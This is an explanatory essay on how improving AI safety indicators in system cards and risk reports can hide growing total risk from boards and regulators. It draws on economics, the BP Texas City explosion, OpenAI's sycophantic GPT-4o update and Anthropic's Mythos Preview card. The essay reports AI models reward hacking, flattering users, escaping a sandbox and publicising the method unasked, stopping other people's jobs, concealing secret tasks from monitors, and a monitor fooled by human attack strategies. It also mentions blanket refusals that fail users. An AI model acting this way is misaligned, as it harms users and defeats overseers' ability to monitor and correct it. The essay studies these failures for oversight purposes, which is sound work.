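# How favourable AI metrics can hide growing risk in reports to boards and regulators

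## What overseers are told, and what it means for a metric to hide a risk

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them and report the results. Boards of directors, regulators, outside reviewers and members of the public use these reports to judge whether a model is safe enough to release or keep in service. An overseer here is anyone outside the team that built a system who must judge its risk from reports. An indicator is a quantity the developer measures and reports as evidence about capability or safety, such as the share of test tasks on which a model breaks a rule.

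A board member or regulator typically has the report but no access to the model. Most safety testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An overseer who doubts a figure therefore usually cannot rerun the test behind it. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) also relies on the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, while empowering government bodies to check their claims.

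Many favourable figures in such reports are sound. But a figure can also improve from one report to the next while the danger it seems to measure gets worse, and the two cases can look identical to a reader.

### Who the overseers are and what they read

Boards are the overseers closest to the developer, yet they may see a risk assessment only after management has reached its conclusion. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out voluntary rules by which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks. Under these rules, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, then receive the decision, the assessment and the internal feedback on it. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily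 on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

Outside auditors are a newer kind of overseer. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that in September 2026 six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

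The public often gets no safety results for a model. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, and only nine models had one at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm gave no comparable count for American developers, and the Chinese companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

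Published evaluations can also leave risks unclear. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations. They grouped the complaints into three kinds: results that outsiders cannot reproduce, results that readers cannot find or interpret, and reports with too little detail for anyone to challenge the developer's claims about risk. When they filled in their own reporting template for a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the fields for safety tests and third-party risk assessment stayed empty, so a reader could not tell whether anyone had run a test.

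One form of report is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to give its capability and safety test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains capability results, an assessment of alignment (how far the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) and the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's policy requires. In the summary, Anthropic reported broadly improved capabilities and a rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as the previous model's, but also acknowledged some increases in misaligned behaviour.

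A risk report goes further by arguing for an assessment of how much danger a developer's models pose, given tests, safeguards and use. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months, instead of one per release. The company must describe the ways its models could cause catastrophe, estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. In its chapter on sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the threat and the models concerned, then argues through numbered claims, including one about what to expect given experience with earlier models. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But a risk report may also conclude that the risk is high.

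The shortest report an overseer receives is a threshold decision. This is a finding that a model has or has not reached a level of capability or risk at which a developer's policy or a law requires further safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the company's own research. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and it still published a report on sabotage risk. An overseer who saw only "not crossed" would not have known how difficult and subjective the decision had become. The yes-or-no form also creates an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic itself argued that its older policy had this effect, because declaring a threshold reached could trigger very costly safeguards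 or even a pause.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Some indicators describe what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A test records only performance, so a low score can mean that the model lacks the capability, or that the testers made too little effort to draw it out with better prompts, tools or training, which evaluators call elicitation.

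The gap matters most for dangerous abilities. A model that completes a hacking task has shown that it can hack, but one that fails may still have the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It gives the example of a system that provided bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release.

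Other indicators describe what a model tends to do, usually as a failure rate, which is the share of tests or real tasks in which the model does something it should not. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tracks the rate of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a higher score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that this rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 test scenarios, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

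Safeguard indicators measure how well protections hold under attack. In the same tracker, attacks using prompts that carry instructions meant to change a system's behaviour succeed 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

An overseer needs all of these because none of them can replace the others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of abilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that the safeguards on those abilities still fail consistently against people who try to get round them. Either finding alone would give a poor idea of the danger. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes progress in ability and progress in safety as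 only partially correlated. It also finds some cause for optimism, since training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general capability gains alone would predict.

### Two opposite senses of "favourable"

A favourable result can be a high score on a test of general ability, which is good news about usefulness, or a low score on a test of dangerous ability, which is good news about safety.

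| Indicator | Example | Good news when it goes | Good news about |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Score on programming tasks | Up | Usefulness |
| Dangerous ability | Score on a test of hacking | Down | Safety |
| Tendency | Rate of reward hacking | Down | Safety and usefulness |
| Safeguards | Share of attacks that succeed | Down | Safety |

General and dangerous abilities often depend on the same skill. A model that gets better at understanding large programs will write better software and will probably also find more flaws that an attacker could use. The same gain then appears as progress in one table of a system card and as added risk in another, perhaps a hundred pages later. A reader who treats every gain as an improvement will misread the table that shows added risk.

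Before Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) could compare safety tests in *Safetywashing*, they had to flip some scales so that a higher number always meant a safer model, turning the proportion of successful attacks into the proportion of failed ones. They then combined twelve ability tests into a single capability score and measured how closely each safety test followed it across a set of chat models. Two tests commonly used to measure alignment followed it closely, with correlations of 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress on safety.

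The gains can be real despite the correlation. More capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, as Ren and colleagues point out, and fewer accidents are good for users. But the same systems could cause more harm if used maliciously, and a score that mostly tracks ability does not show that risk.

Even an indicator whose direction seems obvious can mislead. One example is the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, where a higher rate looks safer. Anthropic pointed out in a post of November 2026 that a model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on such a test and fail the person asking. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company on what it means to claim that a model is safer than its predecessor: "it scored better on a set of evals someone built."

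### Masking

Let R be the true risk that an overseer cares about and M the indicator in the report. Masking occurs when M improves or holds steady while R grows, and the overseer infers from M that R has not risen.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that tidies customers' files. In tests, the old version wrongly deletes something in 2 tasks out of 100, and the new version in 1. Customers come to trust the new version and give it 50,000 tasks a month, up from 10,000 for the old one. If the test rates hold in practice, wrongful deletions rise from 200 a month to 500, so R is two and a half times as large even though M has halved.

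The company's figure is correct. For a customer deciding whether to hand over one more folder, the risk has halved, and M describes it well. M masks the risk only for someone responsible for the total, such as a regulator or the company's insurer, who takes "down by half" to mean that the total risk has halved. So whether an indicator masks a risk depends partly on which risk the reader has in mind.

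Another reason to include the reader's inference in the definition is that a developer who publishes a better M while openly saying that R has grown has masked nothing. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, by itbb, points out that Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it called Claude Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model and rated the overall risk very low "but higher than for previous models". The definition does not require intent, because an honest team can mask a risk from its board and from itself.

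R is also hard to observe. Overseers have to estimate it from incident records, usage figures and judgments about possible harm. A favourable value of M is no evidence of concealment, so anyone who alleges masking needs evidence about R that does not come from M.

Masking has three quite different causes, and each calls for its own remedy.

The indicator may be incomplete. The file company reports its failure rate accurately but leaves out the number of tasks, perhaps because nobody thought to put the two together. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) gives a technical example. Letting a model look up documents may improve its factual accuracy but also expose it to hostile instructions in those documents, and a report on accuracy would show only the improvement. The paper uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test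 setting but that people read as evidence of broader safety. The term is unfortunate, because this can happen without anyone deceiving anyone. The remedy is to measure more or to state what the measurement leaves out.

Overseers may see only a selection of the results. Suppose the file company ran four sets of tests, saw wrongful deletions rise in three, and reported only the fourth. Each reported number is true, and a new metric would not help, because the company already has the numbers that matter. It helps if the company commits before testing to report all the results, and if outsiders have some way to learn which tests it ran.

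Or the statement may be false, as when the company writes that an employee reviews every deletion and no employee does. Better metrics and fuller reporting rules do little to prevent this. Overseers need access to records and people, and penalties that deter false statements.

Regulators waste effort when they confuse incomplete indicators with lies. Treating every incomplete indicator as a lie will push developers to publish less, and a regulator who mistakes a lie for a measurement problem will ask for another benchmark.

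### From the risk to the sentence

Several decisions shape what an overseer reads about a risk, and any of them can introduce masking. One is the choice of what to measure. The file company counts deletions per task, which leaves out exposure (how often, and with how much autonomy and access, people use the model) and severity (how much harm one failure does). Its test may also have reached saturation, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates safe from dangerous ability.

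The test may not closely match real use. The company's test folders are probably smaller and neater than its customers'. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and take more care than it would with a customer's files.

Next, analysts draw a conclusion from the results, such as that the model is below the threshold or that the safety case holds. Two competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. The company also chooses what to disclose. Anthropic's policy, for instance, allows it to redact risk reports for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety, but commits it to disclosing that each redaction exists.

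In the last step, somebody shortens the document for a busy overseer. The file company's engineers may have written a careful paragraph about the growth in use and an appendix on the worst deletions, but the directors get one line on a slide that reads "wrongful deletions down 50%".

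## Why a measured indicator can improve while unmeasured risk grows

Once directors or regulators judge a company by a figure, its employees have a reason to improve that figure. Suppose the file company promises its board to halve wrongful deletions again by spring. Its engineers will then spend more time on deletions and less on work the promise doesn't cover, such as checking whether the agent sends files to the wrong people. Economists had a theory of this well before anyone applied it to AI.

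### Effort goes to what gets measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples was the American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Earlier models gave each worker a single task, so they could not represent a worker neglecting one task for another.

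In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. The employer sees a noisy measure of performance and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured unit. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more work on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how much harder each task becomes as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder it becomes as the worker does more of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces, so the numerator is the value of that unit minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure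 is noisy (σ₁²).

If the displaced work is worth more than the measured work, the best bonus is negative, meaning the employer should penalise good scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a related result for a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. They assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless and that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a bonus in proportion to the measure, the best one then has no bonus.

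The assumption about willingness to work also matters for safety teams. Engineers often study a hazard because they think it is important, even without a reward, but a strong reward for other work can pull them away.

Overseers rarely tie engineers' pay to a metric, but a metric that decides whether a model may launch could create a similar incentive. A hypothetical safety team has ten units of effort to split between two hazards, only one of which appears in its reports. The risk from each hazard is 100/(1 + effort), so the first units of effort reduce it much more than later ones.

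| Effort on reported and unreported hazard | Reported risk | Unreported risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 8 and 2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| 10 and 0 | 9.1 | 100.0 | 109.1 |

Moving three units of effort from the unreported hazard to the reported one cuts the reported risk by a third but raises the total risk by a third. With 8 units now on the reported hazard and 2 on the unreported one, a little extra effort would reduce risk about nine times as much if it went to the unreported hazard, but the team can see no reason in its figures to put it there.

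The damage depends on the team having only ten units of effort. If pressure from the board brings in new staff, and the team can spend 8 units on the reported hazard while keeping 5 on the other, total risk falls to 27.8. With 8 units on the reported hazard, the team would need 11.5 in all to keep total risk at its original level. An overseer who hears that a reported risk has fallen by a third should therefore ask whether the effort was new or taken from other hazards.

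### Goodhart's law

People often sum up this kind of problem with Goodhart's law, which Ren and colleagues quote in its common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a general rule, since many targets remain useful, and it covers several different problems. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) cites work by Manheim and Garrabrant that distinguishes four of them.

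An indicator can improve through selection on noise. If the file company tests twenty versions of its agent and ships the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, and customers will probably see worse results than the test showed. The relationship between an indicator and the risk it tracks can also break down at extremes. Fewer wrongful deletions usually mean a more careful agent, but an agent that deletes nothing also makes no wrongful deletions, and it fails to remove the junk it was deployed to clear.

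A measure can also correlate with the goal without causing it. Customers with tidy folders may have fewer wrongful deletions, but tidying the test folders would improve the score without making the agent more careful. The last problem is deliberate gaming, as when a contractor who wants a low count logs deletions as "moves".

The multitask problem differs from all of these because the measure can stay accurate. In the ten-unit example, the reported risk actually fell to 11.1, so an audit of that number would find no error.

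### Optimising part of what people care about

Economists have long known that a contract cannot list everything the parties want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to AI design, where developers must express their goals as a reward that a system can learn from, and the reward leaves out part of what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when that omission becomes serious.

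In one model, the world has a number of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. An AI system receives an objective that includes only some of them, and it keeps improving the world as measured by that objective for as long as it can.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

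This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is intolerable. It assumes that people's overall utility and the use of resources both rise continuously with every attribute, and that the system eventually maximises its objective. It also needs a condition on the world, which is roughly that going far enough in any direction always leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Optimising any incomplete objective will then eventually bring people's utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. The condition on the world is also necessary, so without it this harm is no longer guaranteed.

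Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a feed that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of these four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective because these are easier to measure.

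Some made-up values show the pattern.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The objective and the overall value rise together up to the middle row, so an overseer who checked the indicator at that point would have found it reliable. After that, the objective keeps rising while the overall value falls back to where it began. So evidence that an indicator tracked the real goal last year is weaker than it looks if the company has been optimising the indicator since.

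The theorem describes what happens eventually, without specifying when. A safety team with a quarterly target is a far weaker optimiser than the one in the model, and laws or professional habits may stop the unmeasured attributes from falling very far. The theorem is a good argument against leaving a fixed, incomplete target in place under strong pressure, but it does not show that every incomplete indicator is misleading.

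### The BP Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Accident*, the tower released its contents like a geyser through a vent stack. The explosions that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, many of them in or around work trailers near the stack.

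Engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous materials contained. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety at its US refineries, CBS News reported. The panel accepted that the improvement in personal safety was real and significant.

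A falling injury rate does not show that the risk of an explosion is falling, because explosions are rare. Suppose a refinery has a fault that will cause an explosion about once in twenty years. In most years the fault adds nothing to the injury count, so the rate can fall year after year while the fault gets worse. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel, 2007) warned that a period without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well and can breed complacency.

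Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar risk with AI, which they call "calibration debt". They argue that after many satisfactory uses, people come to rely on a system faster than the evidence warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this over-reliance. They offer this as a perspective, without data on how often it happens.

BP had other evidence. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces years of warnings about the site. A 2002 study warned of an impending major incident, and a 2003 audit described the condition of infrastructure and assets as "poor". A 2004 audit review referred to "systemic underlying issues", and process safety performance declined further that year. The key risks listed for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone".

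So BP had a reassuring number and a series of alarming documents at the same time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found the company's corporate leadership, oversight and response to reports of serious safety problems ineffective. It urged BP's top leadership to add a director with expertise in process safety, improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety performance. Baker's panel wanted an independent monitor to report to the directors for five years. Neither body seems to have thought BP's directors could judge process safety well enough from the information and expertise they already had.

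The regulator had overlooked similar risks. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that the Board faulted the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, for failing to enforce its own process safety standard at refineries and chemical plants. OSHA had focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The Board considered this focus important but thought it had drawn OSHA's attention away from other areas.

Texas City is strong evidence that people can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound indicator. It is weaker evidence for the multitask model, because a misread injury rate does not show that preventing falls and cuts drew engineers away from process safety. The Board also describes budget cuts in 1999–2000 and 2005, which could have weakened process safety whatever BP measured.

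### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a modest change in behaviour reached a very large number of people. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

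OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed its review. Before release, the company ran a broad set of offline tests, which use fixed collections of questions to assess areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version.

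Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process included no specific test for it and did not yet incorporate the company's research on emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

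OpenAI therefore had to choose between relying on good numbers and acting on a vague unease among experienced people. It relied on the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

Training is part of the explanation. OpenAI scores its models' responses with several reward signals and trains the models to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreeable behaviour. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

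OpenAI also used thumbs ratings as one of the measures in its user trials. Training had pushed the model towards responses that users rate highly, so good ratings in the trials were to be expected and were poor evidence that the model was good for the people using it.

This was masking, and it did not require anyone to hide a result, because OpenAI's own decision-makers took the good results as grounds to launch. But the account comes from OpenAI and gives no scores, and the company wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". Outsiders cannot tell from this account how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward signal.

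OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, then restored the earlier version of the model. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, explain known limitations when it announces updates, and treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch. A sycophancy test covers only the problem OpenAI had just discovered. The promise to block a launch over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good, is more useful because testers may notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it.

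### Safety tests that follow general ability

A company might respond to such an episode by running many more safety tests, but this helps less if the tests mostly measure the same thing. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked general capability closely.

Their capability score comes from principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which the models differ most. Across 26 chat models, that direction accounted for 70.8% of the variation in ability. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

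Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates as strongly with ability is hard to distinguish from another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
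| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A developer who reported only ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores would probably show safety improving with each more capable model. The same models would tend to look worse on the last two tests in the table, because sycophancy and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon both increased with capability in this sample.

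The difference between ETHICS and the sycophancy test probably arises because ETHICS measures whether a model knows what people consider right, while the sycophancy test measures how it responds when a user would like a particular answer. More capable models know more, so they do better on ETHICS. Ren and colleagues also suggest this distinction between knowledge and tendency, but they warn against relying on it without checking the correlations, because plausible arguments about what a test measures have often been wrong.

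Their clearest example of a flawed measure is the Brier score, which researchers often use to assess calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence gets 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% gets 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better because it is more accurate. The Brier score adds a term for calibration to a term that mostly reflects accuracy, and across language models it had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy.

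Gains on a test that tracks capability can still be real, but they are not evidence that the developer has done any specific work on safety. A low correlation with capability does not make a test good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

The data are also old. The most capable models sampled included Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, both from 2024, and developers have changed how they train models a great deal since. The individual percentages may no longer hold, but the more recent findings on agents in *Beyond the Leaderboard* are compatible with the general pattern.

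### When an indicator stays tied to risk

The same theory gives reasons to trust some indicators. In the multitask model, the effect of rewarding measured work depends on whether that work displaces unmeasured work. Some measured work helps with unmeasured work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives a larger optimal bonus. At the file company, better logs of the agent's actions would help engineers find both wrongful deletions and files sent to the wrong people.

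Suppose that in the ten-unit example each unit spent on the reported hazard also reduces the unreported one as much as half a unit spent on it directly. Moving from 5 units on each to 8 on the reported hazard and 2 on the other now lowers total risk from 28.4 to 25.4. The unreported hazard still gets slightly worse, but an overseer who concluded from the falling reported figure that total risk had fallen would be right.

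Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how an incomplete objective can work. The designer includes the attributes that currently matter most, meaning those that add the most utility for the resources they use. Small improvements in the objective then raise overall utility, as long as the system does not waste resources. In the feed example, revenue and engagement were the right targets at the start, when both were at 1. Once all four attributes reached 5, overall value was at its maximum of 20, so no new objective could have raised it and the designers should have stopped the system. Before that point, designers can keep revising the objective as priorities change. Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps producing gains until the attributes in the objective and the next most important one all matter equally, provided that the system does not change the world faster than people can react.

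Safety indicators probably need the same treatment. A company that has spent two years reducing wrongful deletions should expect the next improvement to matter less, and should look for whatever has since become the larger danger. This is hard if the board has tied its targets to the old figure or wants to preserve a long, consistent trend.

An indicator is also more reliable when it is kept away from the people and processes that could optimise it. User ratings would have been better evidence about GPT-4o if OpenAI had not also trained the model on them. This separation is hard to maintain because developers want to fix the problems a test reveals, and each fix makes the test a little less independent.

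Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that a strong reward in the first job does not draw effort from the second. An AI developer could have one team work to a target for wrongful deletions and a separate team, with a protected budget and no target, look for hazards that nobody measures yet. The second team will have few numbers to report, so the board would have to set aside time to hear from it.

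## What a falling failure rate leaves out

The file company halved its rate of wrongful deletions, but the total number of wrongful deletions rose because customers gave the new version five times as many tasks. The benefit of a lower failure rate can also disappear if people catch fewer failures in time, or if each failure they miss does more damage.

### Expected harm

A simple formula combines these quantities for a given period, such as a month:

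expected harm = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure is not stopped × severity

The number of tasks is the easiest measure of exposure. Even if that number stays the same, more autonomy or wider access affects the last two terms, because people have fewer chances to step in and a failure can reach more systems.

Suppose a company replaces an AI agent with a better one, and nobody stops any failures in either case.

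| | Old agent | New agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | × 20 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | ÷ 10 |
| Failures a month | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Cost per failure | 1 | 5 | × 5 |
| Expected harm a month | 100 | 1,000 | × 10 |

Expected harm rises tenfold even though the failure rate falls tenfold. To keep expected harm at 100, the company would need a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, or a way to stop nine out of ten failures before they cause harm.

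Expected harm per task has still halved, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but the new agent does twenty times as much work. A regulator might reasonably decide that the extra work is worth the extra harm, but only if someone reports the total harm.

The terms also affect one another, because a low failure rate is a good reason to use an agent more, give it harder jobs and check its work less often. An overseer who hears that the rate has fallen should therefore expect the other terms to have risen, unless the company has held them fixed. If a hospital keeps a program on the same job under the same checks, a falling failure rate usually means less harm.

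Expected harm is an average, so it can hide a small chance of disaster. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000,000 has the same expected harm as the new agent's 200 failures a month. A company can budget for the 200 failures but might not survive the single loss, so overseers need a separate account of the worst outcomes.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the April 2026 model as its best-aligned "on essentially every dimension we can measure". It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The model was far better than earlier Claude models at research, software engineering and finding security flaws. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

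In adversarial tests, attempts to get Mythos Preview's help with misuse succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, and the model refused harmless requests no more often. Deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. In a new test of whether the model would take destructive shortcuts under time pressure, it did so 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic also used Petri, its public audit tool, in which AI models probe and score another model. Scoring models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ranked an early version of Mythos Preview at or near the top, so the evidence of improvement did not depend only on Anthropic's models scoring other Anthropic models.

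Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. It gave three reasons for the added risk, all of which a failure rate omits. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly, especially if it is good at hacking. It often works in ways that users find harder to follow, so casual checks catch less. And because it usually performs well, people give it more autonomy and access and watch it less closely.

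Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. On another occasion, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions. Anthropic considered the final version greatly improved but did not think the tendency had completely disappeared.

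The card is slightly inconsistent about the cause. Anthropic attributed the higher rate of incidents partly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to slightly worse behaviour in the early versions. Elsewhere, it described those versions as less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. The improved test results were accurate but incomplete if only use had grown, but the tests failed to detect a decline if behaviour had also become worse. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated audits could not easily reproduce the long working sessions in which this behaviour occurred.

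The rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models" comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The company estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful, and then how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security.

Part of the increase came from lower confidence. Anthropic had argued that its earlier models showed no signs of dangerous hidden goals, so a similar new model probably had none. This argument was weaker for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. Mythos Preview was also slightly better at concealment. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a secret task while being monitored, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

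The chance that a failure is not stopped was especially hard to estimate. Anthropic's main monitor was another Claude model that read records of internal use afterwards, so it could help only with damage that people could still undo. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitor. The monitor scored 14 out of 15 against attacks written by AI models, but caught almost nothing when the attacker used the best human-devised strategy. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find such a strategy, because the model knew little about the monitor and could not practise against it. The chance that a failure gets through therefore depends heavily on what the model knows.

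### The errors Anthropic admitted

Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The most important error for overseers concerned the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intent. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out the revealing parts, so Anthropic tries to keep the text away from the code that assigns rewards. A technical error gave that code access to the text in about 8% of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) episodes. The affected episodes involved computer use, office tasks and a small set of scientific and technical problems.

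Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. The same error affected Opus 4.6, the main model Anthropic compared it with. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence for both models, and comparing them cannot show how large the effect was.

Anthropic's checks also failed to catch some flawed training tasks before the model had trained on them. Some of the isolated computers used for training and testing had faulty settings that a model this capable might exploit. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before using a model widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards. The company did not believe its errors created significant safety risks at this level of ability, but it said the same standard of rigour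 would be insufficient for more capable models.

### Had the model overfitted its tests?
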